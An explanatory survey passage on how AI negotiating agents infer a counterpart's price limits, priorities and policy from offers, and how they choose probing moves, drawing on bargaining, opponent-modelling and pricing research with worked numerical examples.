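# How AI Agents Probe and Exploit Unfamiliar Counterparts in Markets and Negotiations

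## What is hidden in a counterpart agent, and what counts as probing it?

AI agents, meaning language models connected to software that lets them act for a user, have begun to buy, sell and haggle with one another. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents trade their belongings in an office marketplace, and the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without a human stepping in. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible in *Virtual Agent Economies* that personal assistants will one day negotiate for most people, and do so more often than any human could. An agent can get a better deal if it knows the worst price the other agent will accept, how it reacts to pressure and where it makes mistakes. The agent that tries to find this out is the *prober*, and the other agent is its *counterpart*.

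A buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's agent can read the listing, the messages and the offers. It cannot see which language model writes the replies, what instructions the seller gave that model, or the control code that decides when to call the model and what to do with its output. It also cannot see the fallback rules, which are fixed responses a developer writes for cases where the model fails or time runs out. It does not know the seller's lowest acceptable price, how urgently they need to sell, or what they want apart from money. In Anthropic's market, one participant asked their agent to go easy on the other traders because they were colleagues, another told theirs to lowball, and a third let their agent buy itself a present for under $5.

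The choice of model alone can change the price. Anthropic ran parallel copies of its market in which different models represented the same people, who did not know which model they had. A broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, sold for $38 when the company's smallest model represented the seller and for $65 when its strongest model at the time did. The average difference was smaller. Across 161 items that sold at least twice, the stronger model earned sellers an average of $2.68 more, in a market where the median price was $12.

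Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, collected 91 agents from a student competition that allowed only two of Google's lighter models. The agents differed in their prompts, control logic and fallback rules, so a buyer that had guessed the model correctly would still have had to learn most of what mattered about its counterpart.

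Some of this opacity is deliberate. Agents from different companies can hand each other work through a standard called Agent2Agent, or A2A. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the standard assumes the agent at the other end is opaque. A client gets a task number, the states the task passes through and a public card listing the agent's skills, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The A2A specification lists "Opaque Execution" as a guiding principle. In a negotiation, a selling agent's owner has another reason for secrecy, because a buyer that could read the seller's lowest acceptable price would offer exactly that.

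### A seller who needs $60 or $90

Suppose a buyer values an item at $100, and the seller's lowest acceptable price is either $60 or $90. The buyer's agent considers both prices equally likely, and neither side sees the other's figure. The experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has much the same structure. A supplier's agent knows only the probability that its buyer has high rather than low demand, and must infer which from the buyer's behaviour.

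A seller's *reservation price* is the lowest price they will accept, and a buyer's is the highest they will pay. The prices acceptable to both sides form the *bargaining zone*. If the buyer will pay up to $100, the zone runs from $60 to $100 when the seller needs $60, and from $90 to $100 when the seller needs $90. *Surplus* is the gain from a deal, measured from each side's reservation price. With a seller who needs $60, the surplus is $40, and a price of $75 gives the buyer $25 of it and the seller $15. With a seller who needs $90, the surplus is only $10. If the seller needed $110, the zone would be empty and the right outcome would be no deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions in its bargaining experiments, where neither party knows at the start whether any deal is possible.

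A counterpart's *type* is the set of private facts that drive its behaviour. In the example, the type is a single number. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three components: a reservation price, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. One seller might be ($60, 0.8, aggressive). A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next move from what it has seen so far, for instance "accept $60 or more, otherwise ask for $5 less than last time". The rule can include chance, such as accepting $70 with probability one half.

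The prober's *belief* is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible types, here 50% and 50%. How much a refusal changes that belief depends on the policy the prober assumes the seller follows. Suppose the buyer offers $70 and the seller refuses. If a $60 seller would always take $70, the refusal proves that the limit is $90. But if a $60 seller would bluff and refuse half the time, then out of 100 such encounters, 25 refusals would come from $60 sellers and 50 from $90 sellers, so the belief in $90 rises only to two-thirds.

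A *best response* is the policy that earns the most against a given policy of the other side. If the buyer makes one final offer to a seller that accepts anything at or above its reservation price, offering $90 always succeeds and earns the buyer $10. Offering $60 would earn $40 but succeeds only half the time, for an average of $20. No other price does better, so offering $60 is the buyer's best response. The two policies also form an *equilibrium*, because neither side can gain by changing its policy while the other keeps its own.

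*Exploitability* is how much an agent can lose, relative to equilibrium play, to an opponent that best responds to its policy. Suppose the seller's agent accepts prices up to $10 below its owner's limit under pressure. Bergemann and colleagues report that leading models do sometimes accept deals that leave their side worse off than no deal. The buyer's best response is now to offer $50, which the agent accepts when its owner's limit is $60, and the buyer's average gain rises from $20 to $25. The seller's side loses the same $5 on average, so the agent's exploitability is $5 per encounter.

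The concept of exploitability comes from games such as poker, where one player's loss is the other's gain. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) built poker opponents by distorting equilibrium play and computed exploitabilities from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a standard unit of stakes). In bargaining, a failed deal hurts both sides, so the prober's gain need not equal the counterpart's loss. Bargaining can also have several equilibria. For example, a seller that values an item at $60 may refuse everything under $90, and the buyer may therefore offer $90. This is also an equilibrium, and the seller earns $30, whereas it would earn nothing by selling at $60. An exploitability figure for a negotiating agent therefore means little without a stated baseline.

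### Policy, objectives and exploitability

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes in some of the observed history and predicts a property of interest, such as the agent's next action, its goals, or a broad class of behaviour like "aggressive". A prober in a market has three main targets: the counterpart's policy (what it will do next), its objectives (what it is trying to get and what its limit is), and its exploitability (how much a best response would gain).

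Learning one of these does not reveal the others. Suppose the buyer's agent has records of twenty earlier sales in which the same seller's agent refused every offer under $90 and took the first offer of $90 or more. The buyer can now predict the seller's replies in ordinary bargaining. It still cannot tell whether the owner's limit is $90, or whether the limit is $60 and the owner told the agent to hold out for $90. Suppose also that the developer added a fallback rule that makes the seller accept the current offer after ten rounds without a deal. The records contain no sign of this rule because none of the twenty buyers lasted more than six rounds. A buyer that offered $1 and waited for the rule to apply would gain $99.

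A buyer that learned of the $60 limit through a leak still would not know that this agent refuses $70. A buyer that discovered the ten-round rule by chance could buy the item for $1 but would learn nothing about the limit, because the rule ignores it.

A counterpart's complete policy, including what it would do in situations nobody has reached, would in principle determine how much a best response could gain. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) uses the fact that when one side's policy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary optimisation problem for the other. Solving that problem exactly still requires a pass through the whole game tree, which is infeasible for a game like no-limit poker, with roughly 10^160 decision points. A prober in a market has less information, because it has only seen replies to moves that someone actually made.

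An agent's objective stays uncertain even when its complete policy is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into a reward function, which states what an agent is after, and a planner, which turns that goal into actions. They proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the goal. Preferring simple explanations does not help much, because an explanation with the goal reversed is about as simple as the sensible one. The seller's agent might want a high price and bargain well, or it might want a low price and always choose the actions that serve that goal worst, and its behaviour would be the same.

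A trader would reasonably dismiss the second reading because sellers prefer more money. But as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, the prober has to assume that preference, because it can't be inferred from the behaviour alone. Even with that assumption, the prober can't distinguish the bluffing $60 seller from the honest $90 seller. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses the common assumptions about how goals produce behaviour. It finds that several reward functions typically still fit the same policy, and that a sufficiently wrong assumption leads to wrong conclusions about the goal.

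Knowing a counterpart's objectives does not automatically help an agent negotiate. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale and gave some of them a ranked summary of what the other side cared about. The informed agents identified those priorities early and accurately in their written reasoning. Yet when only the seller had the summary, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse. The experiments used two open-weight models from 2025, so they show that an agent can know its counterpart's priorities without gaining an advantage, but not that this must happen.

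Zhang and colleagues measure this gap by running the same negotiation under three conditions. The agent either has to infer the counterpart's type, receives the correct probabilities for each type, or is told the type. They then compare the results with a computed optimal policy. The gain from receiving the probabilities measures how much the agent loses through bad inference, and the further gain from learning the type measures how much it loses through the remaining uncertainty. Any shortfall from the optimal policy that remains comes from failing to act well on known facts.

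Exploitability is also a limited guide for a prober because it ignores how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but anyone can beat the program that resigns, while finding the clever line may take a lot of training.

### Watching, asking and testing

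The easiest evidence to get comes from watching a counterpart's ordinary moves. Shapira and colleagues predicted whether an agent would accept an offer, and what it would propose next, without querying the agent. They used only a handful of its earlier games (sixteen in one of their main comparisons) and the public record of the current one. But watching covers only the situations that arise in ordinary play, so twenty sales that all ended by round six contain no evidence about what the agent would do in round ten.

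An agent can also probe by asking a question. In Anthropic's market, one agent asked about a spray-painted jack-o'-lantern, "Are you flexible on the $10 price at all?" A question commits the asker to nothing, but the counterpart can answer it however it likes. Questions can also be hard to tell from offers, because a price mentioned in ordinary conversation may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues removed this ambiguity by making agents submit offers through a separate formal command. The instructions in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* explicitly allow the supplier's agent to use its messages to "negotiate, probe, or justify", and give it a private field for recording its belief about the buyer.

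The remaining source is a move made to gain information. While their poker agent was learning to model opponents, Caen and colleagues made it choose a random legal action 15% of the time so it would see how opponents respond to moves that equilibrium play leaves out. The equivalent for the seller is to stay past round six just to see what happens.

A *probe* is a question or move chosen at least partly for what the reply will reveal. Watching is therefore not probing, and whether a move counts as a probe depends on its purpose rather than its form. When the owner of the folding bike asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55 and the seller's agent countered with $65. The $55 may have been plain haggling, a test of how far the seller would move, or both, and someone who saw only that offer could not tell which. When an agent sends a message to change the counterpart's behaviour rather than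 to learn about it, probing starts to become manipulation.

### What changes when the deal is live

Researchers can run an agent as often as they like, but a prober in a real deal cannot. Zhang and colleagues put each of their agents through the same 1,800 simulated negotiations, and no money changed hands.

An agent's test moves may bind it. If the buyer offers $70 to find out which seller it faces, the $60 seller may accept. The buyer then learns which seller it faced only after agreeing to pay $10 more than necessary. If the seller refuses, the negotiation stays open, but the buyer may have fewer options. Under the rules Zhang and colleagues use, neither side can take back a concession, so a buyer that has offered $70 cannot go back to $60.

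An agent also has few chances to probe. In the student competition, price negotiations lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Delay can also reduce the value of a deal. If each round shrinks it by 10%, one failed probe turns a $40 surplus into $36. The counterpart's patience is limited too, and the prober rarely knows how much is left. In *PrefBench* (2026), which tests seller agents against simulated buyers, the variables hidden from the seller include the buyer's patience and the threshold at which it walks away.

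Every probe also reveals something about the agent making it. A seller who receives an offer of $70 can infer that the item is probably worth at least $70 to the buyer. The agent that wanted the folding bike revealed more than that before it made any offer, because it said in its public request that it had up to $100 to spend.

A counterpart may learn from being probed and change how it responds. Albrecht and Stone note that early modelling methods assumed fixed behaviour, to avoid the complexity of tracking change, and that later methods increasingly allow for agents that adapt. A seller's agent that has received three low offers in a row may conclude that the buyer has little money or is testing for the lowest acceptable price, and in either case refuse more firmly. The buyer then learns less about the seller's reservation price from the fourth refusal than from the first, because the fourth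 is partly a reaction to the buyer's own probing.

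## What do a counterpart's offers reveal about its limits and priorities?

An agent can probe a counterpart without putting it on guard by starting with the evidence from ordinary haggling. Suppose the seller's agent in the running example asks $100 for the item, then $90, then $82.50. If the agent never proposes a deal that would cost its owner money, the owner's limit is at most $82.50, and the buyer can rule out a limit of $90 without any theory of bargaining. To estimate how far below $82.50 the limit is, the buyer has to assume something about how the seller lowers its price.

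### Estimating a limit from falling prices

A simple assumption is that in each round the seller gives up a fixed share of the distance between its last price and its reservation price:

next price = last price − λ × (last price − reservation price) + noise

The share λ is between 0 and 1, and the noise is random variation in the offers. The simulated counterparts of Zhang and colleagues follow this rule, and their λ rises with urgency and falls when their stance is aggressive.

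One price cut is not enough to find the limit. A cut from $100 to $90 fits both a λ of 0.25 with a limit of $60 and a λ of 0.5 with a limit of $80. If λ stays constant and there is no noise, each cut is 1 − λ times the one before it, so a second cut is enough to calculate both λ and the limit. Here the cuts are $10 and $7.50, so 1 − λ is 0.75 and λ is 0.25. The first cut of $10 was therefore a quarter of the distance to the limit, so the distance was $40 and the limit is $60.

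This estimate is fragile. If the third price is $83.50 instead of $82.50, the same calculation gives a limit of about $71, and a dollar in the other direction does even more damage:

| Third price | Second cut | Estimated λ | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $81.50 | $8.50 | 0.15 | $33 |
| $82.50 | $7.50 | 0.25 | $60 |
| $83.50 | $6.50 | 0.35 | $71 |
| $84.50 | $5.50 | 0.45 | $78 |

The estimate depends on the difference between the two cuts, which is only $2.50, so a $1 error is large by comparison. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $3, meaning that about two-thirds of prices fall within $3 of the rule's prediction. The second cut would then be larger than the first in roughly three negotiations out of ten, and in those cases the formula would put the seller's limit above its opening price.

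More offers help a prober estimate a counterpart's limit, mainly because prices level off near it. In *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) surveyed the methods researchers had developed since about 1997. They found that the methods for estimating a limit all assume that an agent stops conceding near its limit, which it approaches as its deadline nears. The deadline is then a second unknown. If a seller starts at $100, cuts its price by $10 a round and reaches its limit on the last cut, its limit is $60 if it has time for four cuts but $80 if it has time for only two. Some methods assume a schedule like this and calculate the limit from the deadline or the deadline from the limit. Knowing the deadline also helps a prober whose own deadline is later, because it can stall until the counterpart gives way.

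Bayesian methods avoid committing to a single number. The prober lists the possible limits, gives each a starting probability based on past deals, and adjusts the probabilities as offers arrive. In the running example, the buyer begins with 50% on each of the two sellers. Suppose it knows that λ is 0.25 and that the noise has a standard deviation of $3, and the seller has just moved from $100 to $90. The rule predicts a second price of $90 from a $60 seller and $97.50 from a $90 seller. The actual price matches the first prediction exactly and misses the second by $7.50, or 2.5 standard deviations. On a bell curve, a miss of that size is about 23 times less likely than an exact match. The odds move from 1:1 to 23:1, and the belief in the $60 seller rises from 50% to about 96%. (The calculation lets noise push a price below the seller's limit. If it cannot, and offers come in whole dollars,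 the belief rises to about 93%.)

So one ordinary offer can be strong evidence, but how strong depends heavily on the assumptions. If $90 sellers tend to be in a hurry and have a λ of 0.75, the rule predicts that they will offer $92.50, and the same offer raises the probability of a $60 seller to only 59%. If λ is 0.25 for both but the noise has a standard deviation of $10, that probability rises to only 57%. Anyone with a log of the offers can run the same calculation, so the log is sensitive even if no message in it mentions a limit.

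The rule also treats the seller's prices as independent of the buyer's. Many agents respond to concessions with concessions of their own, so a large price cut may only mean that the buyer has just raised its offer. One method in the survey fits formulas based on time or dwindling resources to the counterpart's offers. If none fits well, the method classifies the counterpart as reacting to the prober. Baarslag and colleagues describe learning a reactive strategy as a moving-target problem.

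### Priorities in a deal with several terms

Suppose the buyer and seller must also agree on a delivery date and a warranty. A prober that knows which terms matter most to the seller can concede on those in return for better terms on what matters more to its own side. Both sides can gain from such a trade, which is impossible when they negotiate over price alone.

Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, extended the Bayesian approach to this problem. They assume that a deal's value to the counterpart, its *utility*, is a weighted sum:

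utility = (weight of term 1 × score of its value) + (weight of term 2 × score of its value) + …

The weights add up to 1, and each score runs from 0 for the worst value of a term to 1 for the best. To limit the number of possibilities, the method considers only rankings of the terms and converts each ranking into fixed weights. With three terms, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A term's score may rise or fall steadily with its value, or peak somewhere in between. A *preference profile* combines one ranking with one score curve for each term.

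A prober can learn about a counterpart's profile from an offer only if it has some idea of how much the offer is worth to the counterpart. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore assume that the counterpart opens with its ideal deal, worth 1, and gives up about 0.05 of utility per round. After four rounds, the counterpart's offer should be worth about 0.8 to it. Suppose the seller's offer then keeps its ideal price and delivery date but concedes fully on the warranty. If the warranty is the seller's lowest priority, the offer is worth 5/6, or 0.83, which is close to the prediction. If the warranty is its top priority, the offer is worth only 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.1 around the predicted utility, a prober that initially considered the two profiles equally likely would now be 99% sure that the warranty is the seller's lowest priority.

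With a standard deviation of 0.3, its confidence would be only 62%. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that a small standard deviation speeds up learning but can produce confident mistakes. A seller that cares most about the warranty but is desperate to close the deal could send the same offer.

In their tests, an agent used the learned profile to search among deals equally valuable to itself for the one its counterpart would like best. In a four-term negotiation over a service contract, its deal was worth 0.83 to itself and 0.76 to its counterpart. An older strategy that ignored the counterpart's preferences got 0.64 and 0.56. A strategy that used public knowledge about the terms but assumed they all mattered equally came much closer, with 0.78 and 0.77. Every agent faced the same opponent strategy, and the tests measured the quality of the deals, not how closely the learned profiles matched the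 true ones.

The method also requires a lot of computation as terms are added. With five terms and ten possible score curves for each, it has to update 12 million profiles after every offer. Hindriks and Tykhonov's faster version learns each weight and each curve separately. On a ten-term labour dispute, it did about as well as the strategy that assumed equal priorities, but without background knowledge it sometimes proposed deals worse for both sides than an earlier offer.

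*Frequency models* need much less computation because they only count. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic version. Whenever a term stays the same from one of the counterpart's offers to the next, the prober adds points to that term's importance. It adds fewer points as time passes, since pressure to concede grows towards the deadline. For each term, the prober treats the value offered most often as the counterpart's favourite.

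Suppose the seller makes four offers, the last three when 20%, 40% and 60% of the available time has passed. In those three offers, a term that is unchanged from the previous offer earns 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 points respectively. The seller never changes the delivery date, so delivery earns 1.8 points. It extends the warranty from six months to a year in the second offer and then keeps it there, so the warranty earns 1 point. It lowers the price by $1 in each new offer, so the price earns no points. Dividing each score by the total of 2.8 gives weights of 0.64 for delivery, 0.36 for the warranty and 0 for the price.

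The zero is wrong, because a seller that gives up $1 at a time probably cares a great deal about price. Price can change in tiny steps, and the model counts changes without regard to their size. The model also misreads the warranty. The one-year warranty appears three times and the six-month warranty once, so the model treats one year as the seller's preference when it was a concession. Other methods in the survey by Baarslag and colleagues use the size of each concession, assuming that agents concede most on what they value least. These methods need a way to compare a dollar with a day's delay, which usually comes from knowledge of the particular market or from earlier negotiations.

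Errors of this kind matter less when software agents exchange thousands of offers, the setting that suits frequency models best, but Kuru and colleagues note that people rarely exchange more than about ten. A later version of the method compares blocks of offers instead of single ones, and adds points for an unchanged term only if the counterpart has conceded between the blocks. Kuru and colleagues also gave language models only a history of offers and asked them for a full set of weights. In some negotiation scenarios, the language models recovered the preferences more accurately than either frequency model, with no training for the task.

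A prober can also combine a counterpart's offers with its answers to questions. The negotiating agent in *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) asks its counterpart about priorities early on, then checks its inferences against the counterpart's behaviour. It also compares each of the counterpart's offers with the previous one, and classes the counterpart's stance as generous if it now claims less for itself and greedy if it claims more. This classification depends on the inferred priorities, because a seller that offers faster delivery for a higher price could be claiming more or less overall, depending on how much it values each.

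### When the true policy is not on the list

All these methods choose among possibilities listed in advance. The most general form is a *type library*, a list of complete candidate policies. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats each candidate as a program that takes in the history so far and returns a probability for every possible next move. An expert can write the candidates, or software can generate them from the rules of the game or extract them from old records. The prober multiplies the probabilities each candidate gave to the counterpart's actual moves, and shifts its belief towards the candidates with the highest products. It then plans its own moves against all the candidates, weighted by its belief in each. The candidates can learn and react, so this approach can handle a seller that answers the buyer's concessions with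 its own.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the prober's predictions eventually become as accurate as one likes if the counterpart sticks to one policy, the library contains that policy, and the prober starts by giving every candidate a nonzero probability. The theorem sets no limit on how many moves this takes, which is a serious gap when a negotiation may end after three rounds.

A prober can also predict its counterpart accurately without knowing which policy it faces. In a market version of one of their examples, a buyer faces one of two possible sellers, which behave identically until the buyer makes an insultingly low offer. One seller then breaks off talks with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. A buyer that never makes such an offer predicts either seller perfectly but never learns which one it has. If the buyer makes the offer and the seller walks away, the buyer's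 belief that it faced the touchier seller rises from 50% to 83%, but it can't gather more evidence because the talks are over.

The method can break down if the counterpart switches between policies. Suppose the library contains one seller that always holds its price and one that always cuts it by $5, and the real seller switches at random between the two. Once it has done both, each candidate has assigned probability zero to something that happened, so both products are zero and the belief is undefined. Adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them avoids this, but it can keep the prober from becoming confident in the right candidate. If the seller always holds, and the candidates are "always holds" and "holds half the time", the sums leave the prober's belief at two-thirds and one-third forever, while the products would have brought it close to certainty that the seller always holds.

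A library that lacks the true policy can mislead the buyer without any such obvious failure. Suppose the library contains only the $60 and $90 sellers, both with a λ of 0.25, but the real seller has a limit of $80 and a λ of 0.5. Without noise, the real seller's prices are $100, $90, $85, $82.50 and $81.25. After the second price, the buyer is 96% sure it faces the $60 seller. The third price rules out the $90 seller, so the buyer becomes certain of the wrong limit. Its predictions for the third, fourth and fifth prices are too low by $2.50, $3.75 and about $4.40. If it trusts them and refuses to pay more than $70, it loses a deal with a surplus of $20.

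An agent can detect the mistake from the pattern of errors, but not from its probabilities alone, which only compare the candidates with one another and always add up to 100%. If the noise has a standard deviation of $3, any one of those misses is ordinary, but a run of growing misses in the same direction is suspicious. Albrecht and colleagues developed an automated statistical test that checks during the interaction whether a candidate could plausibly have produced the observed moves. They also showed that an agent can sometimes complete its task optimally with incorrect candidates, provided these match the true policy in certain formally defined respects.

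### Different goals behind the same offers

An agent can predict every offer correctly and still not know the counterpart's goals, as with the $60 seller whose agent has instructions to hold out for $90. When a deal has several terms, the counterpart's priorities can also be unclear. A seller that refuses to change the delivery date may care about it a great deal. Its owner may instead have no courier before Friday, in which case no payment would change the answer. Or the date may not matter to the seller, and its agent is holding it back to trade for a better price later. A frequency model gives delivery the same high weight in all three cases, but the best reply might be to pay for an earlier date in the first, drop the subject in the second, and wait for the seller to offer an earlier date in the third.

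Further offers can sometimes resolve this. Hindriks and Tykhonov point out that when several preference profiles predict almost the same utilities for the offers so far, the prober may need more evidence to tell them apart. For example, if the seller has never moved on either delivery or the warranty, its first concession on one of them is informative. But more offers of the same kind do not help against an agent that bluffs as instructed in every round, because the honest seller would have made the same offers.

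The owner's true limit matters if the buyer could wait for the owner to change the agent's instructions or approach the owner directly. Otherwise, if the agent will refuse every offer under $90, the buyer has to pay $90 or leave, even if the owner would accept less.

### Predicting the next move without explaining it

A prober that only needs to predict its counterpart's next move doesn't have to model the counterpart's goals. Shapira and colleagues took this approach, partly because a language-model agent built by a stranger may not resemble any policy in a library of known policies. Their method learns from records of other agents, then adapts to the new agent using a few of its past games.

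The records came from a tournament of about 62,000 games among 13 agents, each running a different language model with identical instructions. In one type of game, two agents divided a sum of money that could lose value with each round of delay. In the other, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of one item. The method was then tested on the 91 agents from the student competition, none of which were in these records. Those agents differed mainly in their prompts and control code, so the method had to transfer to a different kind of variation. For each new agent, the predictor received 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 complete earlier games.

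Each decision becomes a row in a table, with columns for the round, the current and past offers, a numerical summary of the messages, and a label for the agent that made it. A model designed for tabular data takes up to 3,000 decisions from the tournament, along with those of the new agent, and predicts the missing entry without retraining. The label lets the model distinguish the new agent's behavior from general patterns across agents.

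Shapira and colleagues add an unusual set of columns to the table, which they call the *observer*. They prompt a small language model, with one to three billion parameters, to predict the agent's next decision from the public state of the game and the conversation. They discard its answer and fill the columns with a compressed version of its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

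The main comparison was with *direct prompting*, in which a much larger language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the current game and the same earlier games and simply had to predict the next move. For accept-or-refuse decisions, the score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen refused one, so 0.5 is guesswork. For the size of the next offer, 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. The results with 16 earlier games were:

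| Prediction | Table with best observer | Table without observer | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse, dividing a sum | 0.831 | 0.791 | 0.770 |
| Accept or refuse, haggling over price | 0.852 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Next offer, dividing a sum | 0.676 | 0.622 | −0.3 |
| Next offer, haggling over price | 0.862 | 0.857 | 0.506 |

The observer reduced the typical error in predicting an offer on a $10,000 split by 14%, from $552 to $473. It made no clear difference to predicted offers in price haggling, where past offers already contained most of the useful information. The observer's discarded answers were less useful than its activations. When Shapira and colleagues added one observer's answers to the game data, the score for predicting whether a player would accept or refuse a proposed split rose from 0.756 to 0.767. Adding its activations raised the score to 0.793.

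Seeing a counterpart's earlier games helped much more in the division game than in price haggling. For accept-or-refuse decisions in the division game, the best score rose from 0.67 with no earlier games to 0.83 with sixteen. In price haggling it was already 0.81 with none and reached only 0.85. A buyer facing an unknown seller could therefore predict much of the seller's behaviour from how other agents had handled similar offers. That is encouraging for a prober that meets each counterpart only once, but this method needs a large collection of relevant games, which an ordinary trader may not have.

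The comparison with direct prompting is weaker than the table suggests. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a light model from 2025, and the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save money. In a small pilot with five agents per game, they tested it with reasoning on. When the task was dividing a sum and the model had sixteen earlier games to draw on, reasoning raised its score from 0.733 to 0.806. The observer method scored 0.881 on the same cases. In price haggling, reasoning lowered the model's score from 0.720 to 0.642. The pilot is too small to show how a stronger model would do with reasoning on.

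The 91 agents include successive versions from the same 34 teams, so they are not 91 independent designs. The accept-or-refuse results cover 72 of them in the division game and 39 in price haggling, and the test of predicted offers in price haggling covers only 20. All the agents played games with fixed rules and a small set of payoffs. Shapira and colleagues measured how well the method predicts moves, but not how much more a prober would earn by using the predictions.

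## How does an agent choose a move that will teach it something?

Suppose a buyer's agent can predict how a seller responds to offers near $90 but has never seen it receive a much lower one. The buyer can make a low offer to find out how the seller responds. Whether it should depends on how much it would gain from knowing the answer and how much it would lose by making the offer. The calculation is simplest if the seller is *myopic*, meaning that it answers each offer without considering how its answer will affect later ones. A myopic seller accepts any price at or above its reservation price and refuses anything lower.

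### What an answer is worth

Suppose the buyer in the running example wants N identical items, each worth $100 to it, from a seller whose limit is equally likely to be $60 or $90. The buyer makes one offer for each item. As with a single item, each $90 offer earns $10 and each $60 offer earns $20 on average, so a buyer that never changes its offer earns $10N at $90 or an average of $20N at $60.

The buyer can also offer $60 for the first item and then adapt. If the seller accepts, the buyer keeps offering $60 and earns 40N. If the seller refuses, the buyer loses that item and pays $90 for each of the rest, earning 10(N − 1). The average of the two is 25N − 5. Over ten purchases, the three policies earn $100, $200 and $245 on average.

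The *value of information* is what a prober expects to earn if it can act on the answer, minus what it expects to earn if it cannot. Here it is (25N − 5) − 20N, or 5(N − 1). That is $45 for ten purchases and zero for one, because a buyer making a single purchase has no later offer to adjust. A buyer that knew the seller's limit from the start would earn 25N on average, so discovering the limit costs $5 on average, however many items the buyer wants.

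A response is useful only if it could change what the agent does next. Both sellers would accept $95, so the buyer would learn nothing from offering it.

In this example the probe is free, because $60 is also the best offer for a single purchase. If only one seller in ten had a limit of $60, the buyer should offer $90 for a single purchase and earn $10, since an offer of $60 would earn only $4 on average. Opening with $60 would therefore cost an average of $6. But it would give the buyer a one-in-ten chance of saving $30 on every later item, worth an average of $3 per item. On average, the buyer would break even with three purchases and gain money with four or more.

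A buyer that always makes the offer that currently looks best would offer $90 every time. Both kinds of seller would accept, so the buyer would never learn which kind it faces. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this problem to a 1974 paper by Rothschild, who showed that a shortsighted seller can keep charging the wrong price forever because sales at that price give it no information about how other prices would do.

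### When a refusal can end the talks

A low offer may also end all future trade with the seller. Suppose a seller that refuses an offer walks away for good with probability q. In the original example, the gain from adapting shrinks from 5(N − 1) to 5(N − 1)(1 − q), so it disappears only if every refusal ends the talks. The risk matters more when only one seller in ten has a limit of $60, because the buyer gives up a safe $10 per item by probing. Probing then earns 4N + 9(N − 1)(1 − q) on average, compared with 10N for always offering $90.

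| Number of purchases | Probing pays if the chance of a walkout is below |
|---|---|
| 3 | never pays |
| 4 | 11% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 33% |

If the chance of a walkout is one-third or more, the probe loses money no matter how many items the buyer wants. Buying more items makes the answer more valuable but also puts more trade at risk.

*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) studies the extreme case, in which one wrong move always ends the relationship. One of its examples is a company deciding how many emails to send a subscriber, who has a hidden tolerance and unsubscribes once the company exceeds it. Johari and Schmit proved that the company should pick one level at the start and keep to it, although it seems natural to start with a few emails and gradually send more.

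The same argument applies to a buyer that plans to offer $80 for the first item and $70 for the second. A seller that would walk away at $80 would also walk away at $70, so starting at $80 wouldn't keep that seller. If the seller would accept $80, the buyer already plans to offer $70 next, so it might as well offer $70 from the start. The proof assumes that the prober knows how limits vary across the population and that each counterpart's limit stays fixed. Johari and Schmit find that if a bad experience drives users away only some of the time, the best policy is to experiment until confident enough and then settle on one action.

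### Searching a range of prices

With more than two possible limits, the prober also has to decide which price to test first. Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton analysed this problem in a 2003 paper, with the seller rather than the buyer as the prober. The seller has unlimited copies of a product, such as a song, and names a price to one buyer after another. Each buyer accepts or refuses, and the hidden number is the most a buyer will pay.

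Suppose every buyer has the same maximum price, somewhere between $0 and $100. The seller can ask $50, then $75 if the buyer accepts or $25 if the buyer refuses, and keep halving the range. Seven answers narrow it to less than a dollar. *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (Paes Leme and Schneider, 2018) explains that halving works very well if the penalty for a wrong guess is only its distance from the truth, because the total penalty then stays below a fixed amount however long the search runs.

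But a seller loses only $1 by pricing $1 below the buyer's limit, and loses the whole sale by pricing $1 above it. Halving the range doesn't account for this difference, and it keeps testing prices that are about as likely to be too high as too low. The standard measure of these losses is *regret*, which is how much less revenue a seller earns than one that knew the best fixed price from the start. If a seller halves the range until it is very narrow and then charges the lowest remaining price, its regret over T sales grows in proportion to log T.

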